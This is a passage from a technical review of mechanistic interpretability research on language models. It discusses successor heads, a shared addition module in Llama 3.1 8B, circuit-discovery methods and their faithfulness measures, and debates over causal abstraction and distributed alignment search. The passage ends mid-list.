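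Removing the selected heads made Pythia worse at the task and left OLMo unable to do it, but made almost no difference in OLMoE. Even the first two results are hard to interpret. All five heads selected in OLMo are in the first layer, which does basic processing of the input, so removing any five heads there does a lot of damage. In Pythia, removing random heads lowered performance by anywhere from almost nothing to 73 points. Removing the previous-token heads had a clearer effect in OLMoE, where performance fell by 57.6 points. In Pythia, it fell by 28.

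These results contradict the 2023 account less than they might seem to. Xu chose heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by what they write. A first-layer head that attends to the current token may do nothing like incrementing. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) separates the two criteria and uses "successor-like" only for an attention pattern. Xu's test is good evidence that attention patterns don't identify the same mechanism in every model. Finding out whether OLMo and OLMoE contain successor heads in the original sense would require doing the OV calculation and then ablating the heads it picks out.

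### One module for sums and dates

A successor head moves one step along a sequence, but a question such as "What month is six months after August?" requires a longer jump. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the study that linked addition neurons to waves, found that Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve months, although it represents months in a circle when it reads them.

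Swapping experiments located the calculation at the MLP in layer 18 of Llama. They searched for a small set of directions in the activations that carries one variable, such as the starting month, and copied its value from one prompt into another. If the starting month from "six months after October" is copied into "two months after April", Llama should answer "December". Just before the MLP, swaps of the starting item or the number to add succeeded in 93–99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. After it, the starting item could no longer be swapped cleanly, but the answer could. The circular arrangement of the answers doesn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so it can't perform the addition.

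Finding the same layer in every task doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. The researchers therefore moved results between tasks:

- From sums to months: they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The prediction was "February", and such transfers succeeded about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.
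- From months to sums: they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and Llama tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

The second experiment also produced different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both mean March. So at layer 18, Llama has an ordinary sum and hasn't yet reduced it to one of twelve months.

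This helps to explain Llama's mistakes. It answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% when the total was more than 12. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still revealed the right total (here, 30) 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into the right month.

### Several small sums at once

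The companion post, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the addition as several smaller problems that the network solves in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 give the sum's remainders as 0, 4 and 4, and circles with longer periods give its approximate size. Together they identify 14.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, do most of this computation. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the right place on that period's circle. Setting just the two neurons for odd and even to zero made Llama more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

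These neurons may also partly explain the rotation step, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the incoming vector. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depended mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric identities require this kind of multiplication, of a wave for one number by a wave for the other. On plain sums, though, both readings in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker there.

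The next table shows Llama's accuracy after the researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. For dates and times, the table covers amounts up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
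| Months, asked about a birthday | 51% | 34% | 52% |
| Months, asked about a pregnancy | 19% | 13% | 27% |
| Hours, asked about a flight | 39% | 23% | 20% |

The first four rows are evidence that the mechanism works across tasks. The last three test different wordings. The neurons matter there too, but they aren't enough by themselves for the flight question. A general addition module evidently doesn't make a model reliable at every question that calls for addition. Llama's accuracy drops from 81% on the standard month question to 19% on the one about a pregnancy, and the model is also poor at direct questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", which require much the same calculation.

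Weekdays are the untidy case here too. If Monday is 1, two days after Friday is 5 + 2 = 7, or Sunday. But when the researchers copied weekday results into sums, the numbers came out four too high, as if Friday were 9 and Sunday 11. They suspect the cause is the lack of a standard way to number the days, but they don't claim to understand it.

The researchers also had to make the waves ten times their natural size to change Llama's answers through the circles alone, and even then this largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete. The transfers between tasks used natural activations, so they are better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. The study covers one model and only forward jumps, so it doesn't show whether "four months before July" uses the same module. It also doesn't show how Llama gets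 from 14 to February.

### What the general mechanisms share

In each case, the model puts different inputs into a common form before the main operation. This form is a trace of the preceding token for induction, a place in a sequence for succession, and a number for the addition module. One operation can then work on many inputs without having to recognise each one separately. By contrast, GPT-2's year neurons and its cues for names joined by "and" each work only on particular inputs.

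A mechanism can use a common form for different inputs even if its parts are messy. Individually, the 28 addition neurons look much like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Together they are closer to an algorithm than to a collection of heuristics, because they work on shared variables and produce one sum, which the model can use in several tasks. A successor head fits the definition of an algorithm less well, given its bias towards later items and its failures with days and letters.

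Each of these mechanisms also performs only one step. Most of the failures happen before or after that step, for instance when Llama has to number the weekdays or turn 30 into a month.

The reason models develop such steps is less certain. Goodfire suggests that a network with limited parameters benefits from reusing them across related tasks. This is plausible, especially for operations as common as continuing a list, but the experiments on the trained model don't test it.

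The contrast with the narrower cases may also come partly from the inputs researchers chose to start with. Gould and colleagues began with eight sequences and the Llama study with four tasks, while the year and names studies each began with one kind of sentence. Even the names circuit combines a fairly general copying step with narrower steps, so a single label would be wrong about part of it.

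## How can a faithful circuit hide several mechanisms?

The choice of inputs is one of several steps that bias a circuit study towards a single, tidy account of the model. If every prompt follows the same template, the study can't detect a mechanism that the model uses only for other wordings. Researchers also often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did with sums and Franco and colleagues did with names. This makes sense for explaining a skill, but it discards the prompts on which a competing mechanism led the model to a wrong answer.

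Most automated methods then give every connection in the model an attribution score on each prompt. The score estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on that connection. The methods average these scores over all prompts and add connections to the circuit, highest average first, until it is faithful enough, usually at least 80%. In this invented example, the model has a logit difference of 5 on each of 100 prompts. Connection D helps on all of them, while A, B and C each help on only one group of prompts.

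| Connection | 40 prompts | 40 other prompts | Last 20 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

A circuit made of the top three connections includes A and B, although no prompt uses both, and omits C, which 20 prompts depend on. It recovers the full 5 on 80 prompts and only 1 on the other 20. The average is 4.2, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.84 if the empty circuit scores 0. A researcher couldn't tell from the circuit or its score that there are three groups of prompts.

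A score based on the right answer can also be misleadingly high for a circuit that leaves out components pushing towards a wrong answer. Similarly, the isolated names circuit outscored GPT-2 through S2 hacking.

### One circuit for sums and boxes

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks and looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Half of their 600 prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =", and half were entity-binding prompts about objects in boxes. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, which is much faster than patching the connections one at a time. They kept the top 5% of connections. The table compares the resulting circuit with circuits found on each task separately.

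| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is nearly useless on the other's task, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. The mixed circuit seems to combine the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the sums circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. It has plenty of room for both, because 5% of Llama's roughly one million connections is about 50,000.

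The mixture can be uneven. When Rai and colleagues mixed the names task with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit matched the dedicated names circuit once the names task made up 40% of the prompts.

Whether a mixed set of prompts produces a mixed circuit with a good score depends partly on the method. With an older, cruder version of attribution patching, this happened in seven of nine task pairs. The pair of sums and boxes was one of the two exceptions, and its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes.

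### Different versions of the same task

Researchers would not normally study sums and boxes as one task. To find out whether the same thing can happen within a single task, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the wording, the difficulty or the kind of word, but kept the rule for the right answer. For the names task, they added a third person, used the passive ("John was given a drink by"), or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X".

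The researchers found a circuit on each variant and tested it on related ones. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance would explain. To estimate chance variation, they repeatedly redrew the 200 test prompts at random. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
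|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Repeated sequences transferred every time, as one would expect if induction heads perform the same function in all of them.

The largest asymmetry involves lists of eight objects in boxes, where the variants differ only in which place in the list the question is about. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

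| Place in the list | Circuit found on place 1 | Circuit found on place 8 | Circuit found on that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Rai and colleagues say the first circuit drops from 0.93 to 0.27 on the eighth place. But in their full results, 0.93 is the score of the circuit made for the eighth place, and the first circuit starts from 0.80. Its score therefore drops by 0.53, leaving it 0.66 below the other circuit's.

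Most of the loss comes at the very end of the list. This fits the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models retrieve items at the ends of a list differently from those in the middle. That finding doesn't explain why the circuit from the last position works so well on the first.

### What a failed transfer proves

A one-way transfer could mean that one variant's mechanism contains the other's, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. Rai and colleagues say either is possible, and treat only the seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

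A sceptic could go further and say that many of the 86 one-way results depend on the threshold. In the addition results, no circuit falls short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because chance variation is so small. A circuit can also fail because it is weak on both sets of prompts. In GPT-2, the circuit found on prompts with the right name first scores 0.59 on those prompts and 0.52 on prompts with the names reversed. The drop is small, but the circuit still fails because the circuit found on the reversed prompts scores 0.85 on them.

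The overlap between the circuits supports the sceptic. Of all the distinct connections in two circuits, the median share found in both is 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant reach only 0.58. The 0.58 also points to a weakness in the test, which accounts for sampling variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit.

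The seven two-way failures have a lower median overlap, 0.45, but some are more convincing than others. The most convincing is replacing names with letters, which fails in both directions in all three models, by 0.08 to 0.27. One of the weakest is the pair of the third and eighth places in Qwen's lists. The eighth place's circuit scores 0.96 on the third place, while the third place's own circuit scores 1.08. This counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to 1, a perfect match with the model.

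Across the seven pairs, the transferred circuits score between 0.39 and 0.96, far higher than the circuits for sums and boxes scored on each other's task, so the model probably uses many of the same components for the different variants. These results are good evidence that a circuit found on one variant can miss something needed on another, but they don't show how many algorithms the model has.

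### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution scores separately for each prompt.
2. Mark the strongest connections on that prompt, enough to cover 99% of its total attribution, and ignore how strong each one is.
3. Compress this list of marks to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
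4. Run the usual discovery method on each group.

The grouping step does not use task or variant labels. In all three models, when it was applied to a mix of tasks, every cluster contained only one task. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed both ways. All the names prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. In GPT-2, the grouping step separated names prompts roughly by name order, the same division that Franco and colleagues found with another method. In the two larger models, both name orders shared a cluster.

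The evidence is weaker that each cluster's circuit works only on its own variant. Four of the seven pairs showed this pattern clearly, but random groups also showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split.

The researchers also had to give the algorithm the number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. When the algorithm set the number itself, it typically split two or three variants into about ten clusters.

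Separate clusters may not mean separate mechanisms either. In Llama, sums written in symbols and sums written in words formed two perfectly separate clusters, yet the circuit found on each format, when tested on the other, scored within 0.03 of that format's own circuit. The clusters may reflect how the model reads the prompt more than how it adds. Rai and colleagues treat such clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

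### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

A model's mistakes provide another test, because a circuit that explains the model's choices should make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 names prompts, and it preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with GPT-2 more than 99% of the time and explain none of its errors.

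They compared the original 26-head circuit with three that automated methods had found. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output, while Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives results under mean ablation.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when GPT-2 is right | Same choice when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
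| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. When the researchers replaced the ablated activations with values from another prompt instead of averages, the circuits reproduced more of the errors (between 17.6% and 51.4%), but the gap remained.

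A score that rewards the right answer can't fully explain why circuits reproduce a model's errors less well than its correct choices. The three automated methods chose connections by how well the circuit matched GPT-2's full range of output probabilities, including on prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. The rarity of errors can't fully explain it either. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the prompts used to find a circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment on names, giving errors half of the total weight during discovery raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct choices from 98.7% to 91.0%.

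The gap could also arise because models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, so any small difference between circuit and model changes the choice. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the same model gave by almost the same margin. This barely changed the gap for the original names circuit, which still matched 94.9% of the correct choices and 14.8% of the errors.

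Matching made more difference on the science questions. In one Llama circuit, it lowered agreement on correct choices from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so close calls account for the whole gap there. Some Gemma circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors more often than its correct choices. In a small four-layer model that fills in the documentation of Python functions, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct choices under mean ablation.

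### Heads missing from the names circuit

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the original names circuit that would make it reproduce GPT-2's errors. They added 63 heads at particular places in the sentence and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 errors and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on its correct choices.

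Two controls suggest that these particular heads matter. Adding random heads in a similar pattern raised error agreement to a median of 29.3% and a maximum of 41.3%. Making the original circuit favour the repeated name slightly more gave 20.4%, with the same agreement on correct choices. But the improved circuit is much less compact than the original, which had only 26 heads, each at one place in the sentence.

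Many of the 137 errors that the added heads restored depend on the object being given. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and GPT-2 wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The researchers replaced only what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object were "snack". This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. On 68 of those, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output at its original value. So information about the object reaches the S-inhibition heads, which influence the choice of name, and sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

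This is better evidence than the 2026 test in which GPT-2 often failed on "the keys", because Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names. The object's influence would hardly show up in the usual evaluation, since GPT-2 gets so few of these prompts wrong.

### Stable circuits that aren't specific

One way to try to rule out a hidden mixture is to check whether the same components matter on every prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in this top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

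Consistency is the share of a single prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The table gives the EAP-IG results on both measures for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

| Unit | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
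|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The larger units look stable mainly because every task needs them. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating only the components that another task's circuit lacked removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

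Li and Subramani acknowledge that sharing may be a strength of the models. A model that reuses one retrieval operation for many tasks should have overlapping circuits, and induction heads show that such operations exist. But overlap alone doesn't show whether the circuits share an algorithm or only the basic processing that every input requires. The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. Circuits found by two different methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

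High consistency is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. An MLP can appear in every prompt's circuit while different neurons inside it contribute to the answer on different prompts, as happens in the late MLPs in the year task and in arithmetic. Whether a stable circuit predicts success on new kinds of input is a separate question.

Low consistency among neurons is just as hard to interpret. We would expect it from a collection of heuristics, but a model that first computed the answer as one shared variable could also produce it by using different neurons to output different answers.

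## Is there a fact about which algorithm a model runs?

Whether a model runs an algorithm or a collection of heuristics depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. Four likely criteria are uniform treatment of inputs, intermediate variables that affect the answer, a short description, and success on new inputs. The same mechanism can meet some of these criteria and not others.

### Three ways to add two-digit numbers

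There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99, counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately. Each of these methods adds every pair correctly:

- Full table: look up the sum among 10,000 stored answers.
- Column addition: add the last digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the 1 if there is one, and repeat for the tens. This takes a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry.
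- Estimate and last digit: get a rough value for the sum, look up its last digit in a table of 100 digit pairs, and choose the number with that last digit closest to the estimate.

The third method is an idealised version of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is exact if the estimate is always off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5 is accurate enough, since each number changes by at most 2 and the estimate is therefore off by at most 4. For 37 + 52, the estimate is 35 + 50 = 85 and the last digit is 9, so the method picks 89, the closest number to 85 that ends in 9. Rounding to the nearest ten can fail, because 36 + 59 becomes 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105.

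There are 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, so a table of estimates needs 21 × 21 = 441 entries. The last-digit table brings the total to 541.

| | Full table | Column addition | Estimate and last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for numbers up to 99 | 10,000 | 200 | 541 |
| Entries for numbers up to 999 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 40,501 |
| Intermediate variables | none | digits and carry | estimate and last digit |

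Uniform treatment is a weak criterion. The full table meets it if the procedure is "find the entry and read it", although no two sums share an entry. Column addition, which everyone would call an algorithm, takes a different branch when there is a 1 to carry. In the third method, each estimate in the table covers at most 25 sums, so the method can be described as hundreds of narrow rules, one for each entry, or as a single procedure.

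### How short does the description have to be?

Column addition has the shortest description of the three, one that stays the same length however large the numbers get. The table of estimates is only about a twenty-fifth the size of the full table, but it grows almost as fast. A network could also estimate without a table by representing each number as a position on a line and adding the positions, which takes only a short rule. The positions would have to be more precise for larger numbers, relative to their size, because an error of 5 is about 2.5% of the largest two-digit sum but only 0.25% of the largest three-digit one.

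Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, turns short description into a formal criterion. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose links are labelled operations. A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each label with a smaller program. A program P then "admits an f-succinct algorithm" if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

where f(n)/n approaches 0 as n grows. If f is the square root, for example, a program of size 10,000 needs an algorithm of size 100 or less.

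Seiller concludes that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger. There are too few short descriptions for each large program to have its own. For instance, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, but only 2,046 strings of 1 to 10 bits. A large network with arbitrary weights therefore probably has no succinct algorithm. A trained network's weights aren't arbitrary, however, and Beckmann and Queloz note that when a network groks, its measured complexity typically falls as it begins to generalise.

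The definition can't settle whether one particular adder runs an algorithm, because it restricts only how fast f grows. For a program of fixed size, the answer depends on which f we choose, and Seiller leaves that open. The answer also depends on which operations we allow as single steps. For example, "add the two numbers" describes all three methods in one step. Seiller's link between succinct algorithms and compression assumes a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm back into the program, and no such procedure could recover three different programs from the same step.

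### New inputs and changed variables

The full table has no answer for 120 + 45. Column addition gets it right with the same 200 entries, and the third method needs new estimates but can keep its last-digit table. So success on new inputs is some evidence for an algorithm, but it can't define one, because a larger table would also succeed. Beckmann and Queloz mention an extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", a hypothetical system that seems intelligent because it has memorised a massive table of inputs and outputs.

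Changing an intermediate variable separates the three methods more clearly. Suppose each method is adding 36 and 59. In column addition, setting the carry to 0 changes the answer from 95 to 85. In the third method, changing the last digit from 5 to 8 gives 98, the number ending in 8 that is closest to the estimate of 95. Changing the estimate to 55 instead gives 55. The full table has no intermediate step, so we can change only the stored answer.

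This is probably the best of the four criteria, because each method predicts specific answers that we can check. But a neural network's activations aren't labeled, so researchers first have to find the ones that hold the carry or the estimate.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for comparing a network with a proposed algorithm by intervening on both. It works as follows:

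1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, with variables and rules for computing each one from the others.
2. Align each intermediate variable with some part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on a base input, but replace that part with its value on a second input, the source. This is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Make the same replacement in the algorithm.
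4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the outputs match. The formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted to entity binding was also a causal model, though they scored it on probabilities.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and asked what the model has computed partway through. They copied activations from a run on one sum, the source, into a run on another, the base. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 8, the model would normally answer 9 to the base, but each hypothesis about what the copied activations contain predicts a different new answer.

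| Copied activations contain | Value on the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Third number | 8 | 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 |
| First two, added | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Last two, added | 9 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| All three, added | 14 | 14 |

If GPT-2 answers 10, this pair supports the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers and then the third. If it gives the predicted answer on 70 of 100 pairs, the IIA is 70%.

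They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the right activations. DAS rotates the activations into new directions and learns the rotation for which copying a chosen number of those directions most often produces the predicted answer. They copied 256 directions from one layer's activations.

GPT-2 went gradually from representing the three numbers separately in its early layers to representing their sum by layer 11. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes the second number before it has access to the third. But no partial sum fitted every input.

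The hypothesis that all three numbers have been added had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in every layer, even those where GPT-2 hadn't added anything yet. If the copied activations contain all three numbers, they also determine the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it doesn't specify how the network gets its answer. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis could have scored lower.

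### Different algorithms for different inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% could mean that the algorithm is right about most inputs, or that it is a misleading description of all of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) addressed this ambiguity by looking for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members gave the predicted result.

Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs among several causal models instead. In one hypothetical combination, GPT-2 starts by adding the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, and the last two when the first number is 4 to 6. The trivial model covers the remaining inputs. This combination has a strength of 60%, the share of inputs it assigns to nontrivial models. Its IIA measures its faithfulness. The trivial model alone would have perfect faithfulness and a strength of zero.

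To build the best combination, they tested swaps between all pairs of inputs. They then added inputs to each model's group, starting with those on which the model did best, as long as the group's IIA stayed high enough. A second task used 64 logical expressions made from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". At an IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At an IIA of 80%, the single models already covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

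This is a sensible way to describe a network that does different things on different inputs, but the evidence is thin. Both tasks are small, and GPT-2 was trained specifically for them. The same swaps were used to group the inputs and to score the groups, which should inflate the scores somewhat. The strength measure also ignores how complicated the grouping is. If the inputs in a group have nothing in common, the combined model contains a lookup table that matches inputs to procedures.

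Dividing up the inputs also assumes that the model uses one mechanism at a time. That assumption may be wrong for entity binding, where mechanisms that use a position, a word and a pointer can all contribute to the same answer.

### A patch that creates its own path

DAS looks for directions that change the answer, and it may find some that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a tiny network that repeats its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third.

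The first unit is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The base run's units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the input to the output.

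They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used DAS to look for one direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the layer-8 MLP, which the original study hadn't found important, and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average.

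| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP even makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. They call the result an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to find a variable but instead activates a path that is normally inactive. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the direction doesn't reflect something GPT-2 has learned. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks, so DAS can also find variables that the model does use.

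### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They developed DAS, and they make three main objections:

- The test can reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the input, yet it fails the same test. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.
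- The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find a variable, since a useful alignment should have a much higher IIA.
- In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may work only for that pair.

The first objection shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself. Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that the labels in their tiny network are artificial, because rotating its hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. They defend the MLP result by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

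The two groups agree on most of what GPT-2 does. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. They mainly disagree about what to conclude when a direction has an effect that the whole component lacks.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching part of a model's state often has a larger effect than patching all of it. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of the state approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole shifts the output by 4 and one part shifts it by 6, the rest must shift it by about −2. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole without isolating the variable any better.

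The usual way of training DAS rewards it for finding parts with large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside every learned result. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is also somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. This is far less worrying than the MLP direction, whose effect has the opposite sign from that of patching the whole state.

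### Flexible mappings fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but the general definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if nonlinear mappings are allowed, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output.

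The full addition table shows why. Each sum has its own entry, so we can define a mapping that labels every entry with the carry that column addition would have used. If we change the carry from 1 to 0 during 36 + 59, the mapping can translate that change into a state that outputs 85. The table would pass the test for column addition even though the mapping, not the table, does the column addition.

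The problem also occurs in practice, with models that nobody would say implement the algorithm. On the names task, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, which can't have learned to track names. They also found very good mappings for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but it may miss variables that models store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers as evidence that models store some information nonlinearly. They call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its score.

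Their results suggest a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough to reach a perfect score on the names task. The complexity of the mapping is therefore informative about the network, and researchers could report it with the IIA. They could also use a random network of the same size as a control. If a mapping of the same complexity works equally well on the random network, the score is no evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm.

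### What kind of fact is it?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats the question as a real one that experiments can answer. He asks whether language models work partly by processing representations or entirely by memorisation and table lookup. An internal state represents a feature of the world or of the input, on his account, if it meets four conditions:

1. It carries information about the feature.
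2. The system can use that information.
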